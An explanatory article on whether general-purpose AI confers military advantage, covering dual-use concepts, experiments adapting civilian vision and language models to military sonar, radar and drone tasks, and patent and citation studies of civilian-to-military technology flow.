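# Does general-purpose AI confer military advantage? Dual-use algorithms and the civilian origin of military AI

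## What general-purpose AI, dual use and military advantage mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of computer systems that do tasks that normally require human intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Progress since the early 2010s has come mostly from algorithms that learn from examples, and companies and universities working on civilian uses have made most of it. Armed forces apply the same methods to drone footage, supply planning, aircraft control and cyber operations. Political scientists, defence analysts and AI researchers disagree about whether leading in AI makes a state stronger in war, by how much, and for how long. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "general-purpose", "dual-use" and "advantage" in different senses.

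### How a learning system works

An algorithm is a set of instructions for processing data. In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules, but a learning algorithm derives them from examples, called training data. To build a tank detector, an engineer supplies many thousands of photographs with labels ("tank", "lorry", "nothing"). The algorithm uses a large set of numbers to guess the label of each photograph, measures how far off the guess is, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds the engineer stops and keeps the numbers. The resulting program is called a model, and the numbers are its parameters, or weights.

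Most current models are neural networks, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as mathematical structures of interconnected nodes, inspired by the neurons of the brain. Deep learning means training large neural networks on large amounts of data. The report uses "general-purpose AI" to mean models that can handle many kinds of task, such as summarising text, generating images and writing computer code. Narrow AI does only one job, as the program AlphaGo did in playing Go. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

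Compute is the processing power that developers need to train or run a model. Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, pointed out that training a complex algorithm takes costly hardware, while running the finished product takes far less. This difference affects who can have military AI. On that view, whoever builds the model first bears the expense, and others can copy it cheaply. This holds for one copy in one drone, but less well for a state that wants to run a great many copies at once. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect national power to depend on the number of advanced chips a country has as well as on the quality of its models.

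A model also performs worse when its training data differ from the data it meets in use, a problem engineers call domain shift. For example, a detector trained on sharp summer photographs of vehicles will lose accuracy on grainy winter video from a moving drone. The quantity of data therefore matters less than people often suppose. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz argued that China's vast data on its own population would not help it train the algorithms most relevant to fighting, whereas decades of American military operations should have left records useful for logistics, postings and front-line work.

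Armed forces rarely need to build a model from scratch. They can fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller set of data for a particular use. An army might, for example, fine-tune a civilian image model on a few thousand reconnaissance pictures. This is easiest with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and adapt. The army can then do the work on its own machines without the developer knowing. If a company keeps its weights secret, a rival can still try distillation, which means putting many questions to the model and training another model on the answers until it picks up some of the original's abilities.

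### Dual-use and general-purpose technologies

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. A general-purpose technology must meet a stricter test, which Ding and Dafoe (2023) take from economic history in *Engines of power*. It must have great potential for continual improvement and be pervasive, meaning many sectors use it in many different ways. It must also have strong complementarities with other technologies, so that its full benefit comes only when those technologies change too. Factories, for instance, got the full benefit of electric motors only once machine tools had advanced enough for each machine to have its own motor.

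Aircraft engines are dual-use, because airlines and air forces both need them, but they pass only two parts of this test. They have improved continually and they work together with advances in other parts of the aircraft. They fail the remaining part because their range of uses is narrow. They do not change how an army pays its soldiers, breaks a code or schedules repairs. Computers have changed all of these. They kept improving along many technical dimensions, they forced armed forces to reorganise, and a single function, processing large amounts of data, is useful for targeting, logistics and decryption. As a rough check, Ding and Dafoe note that people speak of the computerisation of the military but have no comparable word for aircraft engines. They treat every general-purpose technology as dual-use, but say that many dual-use technologies are not general-purpose.

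The term "general-purpose" refers to the range of tasks one program can do when it describes a model, and to a role across the whole economy when it describes a technology. A program that only sorts photographs is not general-purpose AI, but it is an application of AI, which is plausibly a general-purpose technology, just as a light bulb is an application of electricity.

Writers disagree about how to classify AI. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) calls it the quintessential dual-use technology. Horowitz thinks that description is too narrow because it puts AI in the same class as the Global Positioning System (GPS), and he prefers to compare AI to the steam engine. Hendrycks and colleagues reject comparisons with electricity or the printing press because these leave out the danger, and they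 compare AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology instead.

People who compare AI to electricity will expect slow, broad change that depends on a country's wider industry, while those who compare it to the atomic bomb will look for a single breakthrough on a particular date. Each comparison could also hold for a different part of AI, if the technology spreads gradually through armed forces while one application, perhaps in cyber operations, arrives suddenly.

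### Spin-off and spin-on

Spin-off is when technology moves from military to civilian use. The American military built GPS to guide its own forces, for example, and drivers now use it to navigate. Spin-on is when technology moves from civilian to military use. Project Maven, an American military programme to automate the analysis of drone video, drew on image-recognition methods that companies had developed for other purposes. Horowitz (2018) notes that software for tagging holiday photographs and software for Maven perform the same underlying task of identifying and labelling images quickly.

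AI has moved in both directions between the military and civilian sectors. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the research arm of the US Department of Defense, provided key early funding, and private firms and universities later took the lead. Bowne contrasts AI, whose development is mostly funded by commercial industry and aimed at civilian customers, with earlier military technologies that governments funded for national security.

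Spin-on has limits, though. Unlike a civilian photo-tagging program, a military version has to cope with an enemy who jams its signals or feeds it false images. Some military tasks may have no close civilian equivalent. Horowitz's example is an algorithm that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, for which an army would probably have to fund its own secret research. How much military AI is developed this way matters a great deal to the argument over who gains, because secret research is harder to copy.

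### Three levels of advantage

A claim that AI "gives an advantage" may mean any of three things, and people often cite evidence for the weakest to support the strongest.

A task advantage is the ability to do a particular military job faster, better or more cheaply than an opponent. An operational advantage means winning battles or campaigns more often, or with fewer losses, because of task advantages. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear powers.

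A force can have a task advantage without an operational one. Suppose a brigade's analysts find 60 enemy vehicles a day in drone video, and the enemy also finds 60 targets a day. The brigade then installs a model that finds 300, which makes it five times as good as its enemy at finding targets. But its guns still receive only enough shells to engage 50 targets a day, so it hits 50 vehicles a day, as it did before. Commanders can choose better targets from the longer list, and some analysts can move to other work, but the front line may not move. If the brigade had enough shells for 300 targets, the same model would have multiplied its strikes by five. A test of the model alone would produce the same score in both situations.

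Ammunition is only one possible bottleneck. Military scholars define effectiveness as the process by which armed forces turn resources into fighting power, and organisation is a large part of that process. Horowitz's 2018 article recounts that the Germans, the French and the British all had tanks, lorries, radios and aircraft in the Battle of France in 1940, but the Germans gained their edge by using them in combination.

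A second gap lies between winning military operations and achieving political objectives. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American forces dominated the air and carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days. Scharre (2026), in *Losing the War of the Future*, nevertheless judged that the United States had not achieved its objectives, with the Iranian government still in place and still in control of traffic through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran also has no nuclear weapons, whereas a decisive advantage would have to work against states that do.

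The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which his book *Superintelligence* (2014) described as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Later writers have tried to define it more exactly. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) equates it with having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by one's opponents, a very demanding condition. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries in other ways while their nuclear deterrents still work, from a "strategic monopoly", in which the deterrents fail as well. Only a strategic monopoly counts as decisive in the sense used here.

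The dividing line is second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The leader can threaten a rival that has this ability, outproduce it and perhaps beat it in a limited war, but cannot safely dictate to it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating rivals may be much harder than destroying them, since the holder of the advantage may also have to be safe from attack, both now and in the future.

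### Advantage as a moving gap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) write in *The Manhattan Trap* that "Advantage is necessarily relative". If AI lets two opposing armies plan their strikes twice as fast, both improve but neither gains on the other. The machine gun, one of Horowitz's examples, helped attackers when only one side had it, but when both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it helped produce the stalemate of the First World War.

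The size of an advantage depends on the gap between what the leader and the rival can do, and its value depends on how long that gap lasts. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* warns of "shrinking windows of superiority" if adversaries field autonomous systems and adapt their countermeasures faster than the United States does. A six-month lead may matter much more in a four-week war than in a four-year one.

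It depends, too, on how much of the technology each side puts to use. Horowitz's term for the relevant ability is adoption capacity: the money and the organisational change that an armed force can muster to take up something new. A laboratory's lead over foreign laboratories is therefore a different quantity from an army's lead over foreign armies, and simple arithmetic connects them:

*lead in the field = lead in the laboratory + rival's adoption delay − leader's adoption delay*

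Suppose the leading country's laboratories are 8 months ahead, but its armed forces take 36 months to bring a new model into service and its rival's take 24. Its lead in fielded models is then 8 + 24 − 36 = −4 months, so it would go to war with models 4 months behind its rival's. The figures are invented, and the formula leaves out how widely each side uses its models, which may matter more than how recent they are. But the example shows why ranking companies by the quality of their models cannot settle which country is militarily ahead.

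### Three positions

The levelling position is that AI narrows the gap between strong and weak militaries, because technology that civilian industry develops spreads quickly to everyone. Horowitz accepts this under certain conditions, including that computing costs do not shut out all but the richest. Drezner (2019), in *Technological change and international relations*, makes the argument about general-purpose technologies as a class, with nuclear weapons and the Internet as his main cases. In the most recent version, Scharre argues that the United States will not have the kind of advantage in drones and AI that it once had in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons.

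According to the reinforcing position, a general-purpose technology strengthens existing military leaders when they can draw on a stronger civilian industry than their challengers can. Ding and Dafoe base this position on a study of how armed forces adopted electricity.

The decisive position is that a large enough lead in AI could allow one state or organisation to dominate all the others. Bostrom set out this possibility, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has since asserted that the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also take the possibility seriously, though they expect rivals to sabotage any project that came close.

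These positions conflict less directly than their names suggest, because they concern different kinds of AI and different periods. Horowitz was writing about narrow AI over roughly the next two decades. In 2018 he thought it unlikely that any country would gain an unassailable lead in general AI, though in a later essay he accepted that a breakthrough in general AI would give the first mover a substantial advantage. Ding and Dafoe suggest that, if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, its full military effects may not appear until around the 2050s. Work on decisive advantage mostly concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Cheap drones could narrow the gap between stronger and weaker militaries in one kind of fighting this decade while countries with strong industries pull ahead in another, and neither outcome would show whether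 superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

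## Technical studies: how civilian algorithms carry over to military tasks

Engineers sometimes call learning algorithms "application-agnostic", meaning that the same algorithm works for any purpose. If this held all the way to battlefield use, any army could turn a civilian model into a military one in a few days, which would strongly support the levelling position. Since 2025, several groups have tested parts of this idea by taking models that companies had trained on ordinary photographs or web text and measuring how well they performed on military material, with and without further training.

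### The training objective

Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, trained neural networks to spot targets in sonar images of the seabed, a job navies do when they hunt for mines. Their training objective is the standard one, and it would serve equally well for sorting holiday photographs. Averaged over n examples, it is:

*best θ = the θ that minimises (1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)*

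Here xᵢ is one example, such as an image, and yᵢ is its correct label. θ stands for all of the model's parameters, f(xᵢ; θ) is the guess the model produces with those parameters, and L, the loss, measures how bad the guess is. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If an image shows a target and the model puts the probability of a target at 90%, the loss is 0.11. If it puts the probability at 10%, the loss is 2.30. Training brings the average down by repeating a small correction many times:

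*new θ = old θ − λ × (slope of the loss with respect to θ)*

The number λ sets the size of each step.

In both formulas, only the examples, the labels and the loss depend on whether the intended use is military or civilian. An engineer could replace the sonar images with X-rays and the label "target" with "tumour", and leave the rest of the program unchanged. The same formula describes language models, where x is a stretch of text, y is the next word, and the loss is high when the model gave that word a low probability.

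The choice of loss matters because it reflects a human judgement about which mistakes are worse. On the seabed, harmless objects vastly outnumber targets, so a network can achieve a low average loss by classifying nearly everything as harmless. Moore and colleagues therefore used a "focal loss", which gives less weight to easy examples that the network already gets right. An army that considers a missed missile launcher worse than a lorry bombed by mistake, or the reverse, can build that judgement into L as well.

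The tools that support these algorithms also have both civilian and military uses. The fruit detector in *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026) runs on a Jetson, a small processor that Nvidia sells for robots and cameras. Steckler (2026) notes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that both Russian and Ukrainian drones have carried Jetson hardware, which Russia obtains through grey-market suppliers.

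### From everyday photographs to a drone

Few armies have enough labelled images to train a good detector from scratch, so they usually fine-tune a model pre-trained on a large civilian dataset. The vehicle detector in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) is a typical example.

Its developers pre-trained it on Microsoft COCO, a public collection of 328,000 everyday images in which people have marked 2.5 million objects, including cars, apples and clocks. This pre-training produces parameters that respond to edges, corners and simple shapes and are therefore useful for almost any picture. The developers then fine-tuned the detector on COWC, a set of more than 25,000 small colour images of towns seen from above, with the vehicles marked. Fine-tuning uses the same formula with new examples and labels. It starts from the COCO parameters, so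 the detector only has to adjust to small vehicles seen from overhead.

To put such a detector on a drone, engineers usually have to compress it. Storing each parameter as a 16-bit number instead of a 32-bit one halves the memory, and using an 8-bit number quarters it, so a model with 28 million parameters shrinks from 112 megabytes to 56 or 28. *Lightweight Image Classification of Raptor Species for Edge Devices* (2026) reports how this affects the accuracy of a program that identifies birds of prey on a Jetson Orin Nano. The program was right 92.6% of the time with 32-bit numbers, 92.7% with 16-bit numbers, and 85% with 8-bit numbers. Training the network to tolerate the lower precision raised the 8-bit figure to 89%.

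Greater speed also reduces accuracy. The drone-image detector in *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) draws 11.4 watts on the same Jetson and processes 24 frames a second, just above the 20 that its developers treat as the minimum for a drone flying below 30 kilometres an hour. Two rival detectors processed 37 and 42 frames a second, but their accuracy scores were 2.9 and 4.4 points lower.

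### Civilian vision models on military images

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) asked whether armed forces still need their own training images. The researchers came from European research institutes and defence firms, including TNO, Fraunhofer and Rheinmetall. They tested eight families of civilian detectors, both as downloaded and after fine-tuning on VisDrone, a public set of drone images of Chinese cities and suburbs. They used a non-public military collection of 3,316 frames from 80 videos, showing people, cars, T-72 tanks and other armoured vehicles, sometimes partly hidden by trees or rain. Nobody outside the project had access to this collection, so none of the detectors could have trained on it.

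The detectors were scored by average precision, a figure out of 100 that rises as a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. After fine-tuning on the civilian drone images, one of the better detectors, RT-DETR R50, rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial footage but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on ground footage. All eight detector families improved on aerial footage and got worse on ground footage. No model scored above 10 on small objects seen from the air under a stricter version of the score.

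Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. They are probably right, but their experiment supports this only indirectly, since they used the military images only for testing. Some of the low scores also exaggerate the problem. Civilian detectors tended to lose marks for leaving the gun barrel out of a tank's outline, which would hardly matter to a gunner. In another respect the test was lenient, because it merged all vehicles into one class, so a detector could get full marks without distinguishing a tank from a bus.

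Radar is a harder case for civilian models. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds an image from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud, but the images are grainy, and the same vehicle looks different from each angle. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, Inkawhich (2025) tested civilian vision models on such images at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. He focused on DINOv2, an open model that Meta trained on web photographs without labels. In this kind of training, called self-supervised learning, the model might, for example, have to produce matching descriptions of two different crops of one picture.

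Inkawhich froze each model, used it to turn radar images into lists of numbers, and gave every test image the label of the most similar training image. He repeated this on ten vehicle-recognition tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Further training on unlabelled radar images | Average accuracy over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86 million | none | 29.5% |
| DINOv3, largest version | 6.7 billion | none | 34.4% |
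| DINOv2, adapted | 86 million | about 110,000 images | 61.6% |
| DINOv2, adapted further | 86 million | about 178,000 images | 79.6% |

Making the civilian model 78 times larger added five points, while training on a fairly small set of radar images added more than thirty. The second gain somewhat overstates the benefit, because the extra 68,000 images came from the same collection as seven of the ten tasks, though they did not include the test images. That collection, ATRNet-STAR, was released publicly by a Chinese group with members at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. An American military laboratory got its best result by training an American company's model on these images.

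The civilian model does better when labelled images are plentiful. Inkawhich also fine-tuned the unadapted DINOv2 separately for each task on labelled radar images, adjusting about 1.35 million parameters. Its average rose to 71.7%, close to the 73.5% of the version already trained on 110,000 radar images. With only ten labelled images of each vehicle, the radar-trained version was 7.3 points ahead, but with about 100 or more, the civilian model was slightly better.

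Other radar images give much worse results. Hirsch, Hopgood and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models*, used Meta's later DINOv3 to sort blurry radar images of ten civilian vehicle types around Dayton, Ohio. The unadapted model was right 26.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Fine-tuning on radar images raised this to 29.8%. The group then averaged the model's numerical descriptions of ordinary aerial photographs of each vehicle type, such as buses, and trained the radar version to place radar images of that type near the average. This raised accuracy to 33.3%.

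When they counted cars, vans and pickups as a single class, the score was 52.2%. Answering "light vehicle" every time would have scored 40%, so even this is a limited success. The photographs helped, but they could not supply detail that the radar images lacked.

The strongest evidence for transfer comes from the sonar experiment. Moore and colleagues used images from three stretches of sea and always tested on a stretch left out of training. One of their networks, ResNet-101, scored 54.4 in average precision when it started from random parameters, 65.5 after pre-training on radar images, and 73.7 after pre-training on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. This is surprising because sonar images look much more like radar images than like photographs. The researchers suspect that ImageNet's size and variety outweigh the lack of resemblance. In a wider comparison, all 14 of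 their networks gained from ImageNet pre-training, by between 0.1 and 59 points.

A review of the radar field supports the same conclusion. In *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 115 models, 40 of which combine images with language. Among those 40, the models built specifically for radar did not significantly outperform models trained on a mixture of sensors. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of labelled radar data. They pooled scores from the original publications and did not rerun the models, so they could have missed a moderate difference.

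### Language models

In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) claim that a small military model can match a leading civilian one. All of them work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells the system, so their choice of tests deserves a close look. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, on 1.6 million questions and answers about military matters. One language model summarised each military document, another wrote questions and answers from it, and a third kept, corrected or discarded them.

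EdgeRunner compared its model with GPT-5, then one of the best models available, on four sets of questions. It ran each set at three "reasoning" settings, which control how much working a model writes out before it answers. The last three columns give the result for EdgeRunner's model.

| Test set | Questions | Origin | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mostly infantry | 180 | AI-assisted, checked by officers | tie | tie | win |
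| Combat medic | 446 | AI-assisted, checked by officers | tie | tie | loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | written by a former Army expert | tie | tie | tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | AI-assisted, checked by officers | loss | win | win |

The record of three wins, seven ties and two losses does not establish parity, because a tie here means only that the test could not separate the models. On the cyber questions at the medium setting, EdgeRunner's model made about 39% more errors than GPT-5, but this counted as a tie because the uncertainty on 142 questions was so large. All three wins came on sets that the company had made with an adapted version of the system that wrote its training material. The staff removed overlapping questions, but the rest would still resemble the training material in style and subject. EdgeRunner's model had no wins on the one set that a person wrote from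 scratch.

Another language model graded the answers. The company keeps the questions and the absolute scores secret, though American service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. The main comparison also leaves out the original gpt-oss-20b, so it does not show how much the military training added.

The results do support the narrower claim that a model small enough for a laptop can answer questions about American military publications roughly as well as a leading model that needs a data centre. The untuned gpt-oss-20b produced 95 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on a high-end laptop, against 155 for GPT-5 over the internet. A soldier whose connection the enemy has cut may gladly accept the slower speed.

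Park, In and colleagues (2026), at two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems, took a similar approach in *SALUTE*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight Chinese model, first on about 107 million tokens of published American military documents, then on 255,000 questions and answers, and finally on pairs of better and worse answers. They mixed in general material at every stage to preserve the model's other abilities. They report strong results on defence questions, with general ability largely intact. Language models wrote and filtered their test questions too, although Park and colleagues kept the source passages for those questions out of training.

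Both projects mainly test whether a model can recall and explain what official publications contain. That is useful to a staff officer, but explaining the doctrine for a river crossing is much easier than planning one under fire. In *From Data to Victory*, an article in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) give a reason to expect slower progress on planning. Models became good at writing code partly because so much code is online and partly because a program can check whether the answer works. There is little high-quality data on warfighting, which they call "a fundamental limitation". They also argue that armed forces do not need the newest model, and that a good enough one with the right data will often do. If so, an army gains less from a lead in frontier models than from a lead in relevant data.

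Civilian safeguards also carry over to military use. Developers train their models to refuse requests that look harmful, which is sensible for public use but can interfere with military tasks such as directing artillery. FitzGerald and colleagues list these refusals among the problems they have yet to solve.

### What does not carry over

Domain shift is the best-measured obstacle. Inkawhich fully fine-tuned the civilian model DINOv2 to recognise 40 vehicle types in radar images. Its accuracy was 99% under the same conditions as in training and 96% when the radar used a different frequency band. Accuracy fell to 44% when the radar was pointed down at a steeper angle, and to 24% when the vehicles stood in more cluttered surroundings. The best of Inkawhich's radar-trained versions reached only 48% in the cluttered scenes. This is a problem for targeting because an enemy can choose where to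 put its vehicles.

More varied data would help, but armed forces have trouble producing it. Meta trained DINOv3 on 1.7 billion images, whereas radar collections for training still hold fewer than a million. Steckler quotes the manager of Project Linchpin, a US Army programme for supplying AI, as saying in 2024 that the Army's data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled. The US Navy captures only a tiny share of the data its warships produce. Horowitz expected decades of operations to give the United States an advantage in military data, but they can do so only if someone first collects and organises the records. The lack of labels may be the smaller part of the problem, since Inkawhich got his largest gains from unlabelled radar images.

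Training minimises a model's average error, but a low average error on past images gives little protection against an enemy who looks for the examples on which the error is worst. US Marines once got past an AI camera by hiding in cardboard boxes and pretending to be trees. In Ukraine, both sides use inflatable and plywood decoys, smoke, and cloaks that hide body heat. Steckler adds that China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

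Weight and power set another limit. The best object detectors for small devices do roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions, according to Steckler, and models that reason in language run too slowly on such hardware for combat. A large aircraft can carry a bigger processor and more sensors, but the cheap, expendable drones common in Ukraine cannot. Small processors keep improving, so this limit is likely to ease sooner than the others.

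Armed forces also have to show that a system will work before they rely on it, and civilian testing covers only part of what they need. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) reviews the methods of fortiss, a German software research institute, and notes what civilian use had established about each one and what remained open.

| Method | Civilian evidence | Still open for defence |
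|---|---|---|
| Automated search of a simulator for dangerous situations | automatic emergency braking in cars | jamming, false signals, loss of a sensor |
| Low-power chips that learn on the device | recognising the wearer's movements | deliberately misleading sensor input |
| Wireless networks with guaranteed delivery times | industrial interference | changing to delayed delivery under jamming, and back |
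| Computer models for designing and checking whole systems | cars and aircraft | realistic defence systems, with continuous safety checks |

They place most of these methods at level 5 or 6 on NASA's nine-level technology readiness scale, and the networks at 6 or 7. These levels roughly mean that a technology works in a realistic trial but has no record in regular service. The institute is rating its own work and offering itself as a partner, so the ratings may be generous, but it had no obvious motive to invent the gaps.

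The simulator search is close to military use, but the evidence for it is still civilian. The existing program looks for situations in which a car brakes too late. Sofia and colleagues propose to keep the program and change only what it looks for, for example to the kind of jamming that makes a drone lose its way. The change is small, but an army will learn nothing about its drone until someone runs the new tests.

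### False alarms when targets are rare

Even a detector that kept its laboratory accuracy in the field could mislead its users. Take one that finds 90% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It scans 10,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. It finds 9 of them, and it also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless objects, which is about 100. Of its 109 alarms, only about 8% are real. In general:

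*share of alarms that are real = (d × p) / (d × p + a × (1 − p))*

Here, d is the share of targets that the detector finds, a is the share of harmless objects that it flags, and p is the share of all objects that are targets. The answer depends on the detector's quality, measured by d and a, but just as much on p, which depends on the battlefield.

Published tests often contain far more targets than a real search would. Moore and colleagues adjusted their sonar test data to contain about 7 targets for every 30 harmless objects, while the separate set they used to monitor training had 1 for every 159. For the detector in the example, about 95% of alarms would be real at the first ratio and 36% at the second. An officer who read only the test results could reasonably expect the system to perform much better than it would in a real search.

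These error rates are harmless in a photo library, where someone searching 10,000 pictures for a dog gets 9 dogs and 100 other things, and scrolls past the mistakes. In targeting, each mistake may be a family car. The outcome depends largely on whether someone checks the alarms before firing. If an analyst takes a minute to check each object, the detector provides a large task advantage by cutting the work from 167 hours to less than two, though it misses one target. If a commander fires on every alarm, eleven out of twelve strikes hit something harmless.

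A second sensor can help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, requiring both sensors to agree would leave about 8 real targets and 1 false one. But a good decoy has the right shape and gives off heat, so it may fool both.

"Application-agnostic" therefore accurately describes the training method, which is the same for fruit, birds and tanks. It is only partly true of a trained model, because civilian parameters are usually a much better starting point than random ones but perform poorly on radar or aerial images until someone trains them further on suitable data. It is least true of a fielded system, whose value depends on its processor, its surroundings, enemy deception and the consequences of a mistake. Rivals can all download the method and many of the models, so any lasting advantage must come mostly from the data, testing and integration that each armed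 force has to supply for itself.

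## Papers, patents and budgets: where military AI comes from

Laboratory tests can show that a civilian model is a good starting point for a military one, but not how often armed forces and arms makers have built on civilian work or who paid for that work. Researchers have studied those questions using patents, scientific papers and budgets. The budgets leave little doubt that most research money is now commercial. The patents are harder to interpret, and two of the main studies seem at first to contradict each other.

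### How a citation study works

A patent is a public document that describes an invention and lets its owner stop others from copying it for a limited period. Patent offices sort patents into classes by subject, and most patents cite relevant earlier patents and papers. To study the flow of knowledge, researchers first decide which patents are military, using the class, owner or wording, and then count the citations between military and civilian patents. A missile maker's patent that cites a civilian patent on tracking cyclists in video counts as one case of spin-on.

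This method misses a lot. The missile maker might instead hire the inventor, or download the inventor's software and build it into a weapon, and neither may leave a citation. Governments can keep patents secret, and companies can keep inventions as trade secrets. In *LinkedIn als Barometer*, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2021) proposed following people's careers on LinkedIn to catch some of the knowledge that moves with staff.

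A citation also does not prove that anyone used the earlier work. *Tracing the Flow of Knowledge From Science to Technology Using Deep Learning* (2025) warns that citations are rare and that inventors may choose them strategically. *Interpreting Paper-to-Patent Citations in AI-Related PMC Articles* (2026) examined citations in the reverse direction, from scientific papers to patents, and found that most were neutral background references.

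### Did civilian AI reach weapons patents?

*Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* (Schmid, Riebe and Reuter, 2022), the study that looked most directly for civilian AI in weapons patents, found no citation linking an AI patent to a weapons patent. It covered 5,365 patents from European Union countries, published between January 2008 and June 2018. Patents in class G06N, which covers neural networks and similar computing methods, were treated as civilian AI, and those in classes F41 and F42 as weapons and ammunition. Only 724 of the patents cited any others, making 2,438 citations in total. Weapons patents accounted for 1,890 of these and AI patents for 524, with 24 of unknown origin.

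The team also sorted German patents by company, since an arms maker can file a patent in a civilian class. This added only three cases of civilian companies citing defence companies' patents and one of a defence company citing another's AI patent (Airbus citing Lockheed Martin). Rheinmetall, the German arms maker, cited its own patents 231 times. Schmid and colleagues concluded that their results contradict the common claim that AI passes easily from civilian to military industry.

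None of the 1,890 sampled citations from weapons patents went to AI patents, which suggests that such direct citations are rare. If 0.16% of the weapons patents' citations had gone to AI patents, a sample of this size would have contained none only about 5% of the time, assuming the citations were independent. The result is much weaker evidence about military AI, because a drone that recognises lorries may be classified as an aircraft or an image-recognition system rather than under guns and ammunition. The sample also ends in mid-2018, when the Project Maven drone-video programme was barely a year old.

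A far larger study used a broader definition and found plenty of spin-on. Caviggioli, De Marco and Scellato (2020), in *Investigating the capabilities and the competitiveness of the EU*, examined 10 million patent families (groups of patents on the same invention in different countries) from 2002 to 2015 for the European Commission's research service. They counted a family as military if it was classified under weapons, contained a military keyword or had an owner on a list of defence firms. This gave 85,034 military inventions, or 0.9% of the total.

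Caviggioli and colleagues found about four times as many civilian inventions with a later military application (spin-on) as military inventions with a later civilian one (spin-off). Yet only about 1.5% of non-military inventions crossed over, compared with roughly half of military ones. Both results are possible because there are about a hundred times as many non-military inventions, which gives the military more inventions to borrow from and gives each military invention more chances to be borrowed. After adjusting for the number of patents that could have made a citation, spin-on was still 3.6 times as common as spin-off.

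Some arms makers drew heavily on civilian work. At Exelis, an American defence electronics firm, 92% of patents built on earlier civilian inventions, as did 84% at Bell Helicopter. For BAE Systems and Northrop Grumman, the share was about half or less. IBM, Samsung and Microsoft were the civilian companies whose inventions were most often put to military use.

These figures cover every kind of technology, so they cannot establish how much AI moved from civilian to military use. They also do not show an overall increase in spin-on. The share of civilian inventions with a military application fell from 1.6% in 2002 to 1.3% in 2009, and military patents came to rely more on earlier weapons technology. Computing was a significant exception, as military inventors drew on it more over the period. That is consistent with the idea that AI differs from chemicals or textiles in this respect, though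 most of the data predate the spread of deep learning.

### Computer vision and surveillance

Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video, has a better-documented path from research to use. Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023), in *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, collected more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They labelled a patent as surveillance-related if it contained any word from a list of surveillance terms.

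Among papers cited by patents, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. The number of such papers rose more than fivefold, while the number cited only by other kinds of patent stayed about the same. A close reading of 100 papers and 100 patents found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2025. The United States and China produced far more of the papers cited by surveillance patents than any other country.

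The 79% is the share of papers with at least one citing patent that contains a listed word. Among the patents themselves, about 11,000 of 23,000, or a little under half, contained one. The share of papers is higher because a single such patent is enough for a paper to count, so widely cited papers are very likely to qualify. If half of all patents contain a listed word and a paper has three citing patents, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Inventors also like to list every possible use of their invention, so a patent on counting shoppers may mention "surveillance" in passing.

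Kalluri and colleagues show that the civilian field has worked for decades on detecting and tracking people, and that inventors of security products have noticed this work. Surveillance, however, is not the same as military use. Software that follows a person through a railway station has an obvious use in following a soldier across a field, but the researchers did not test whether any army had adapted it for that purpose.

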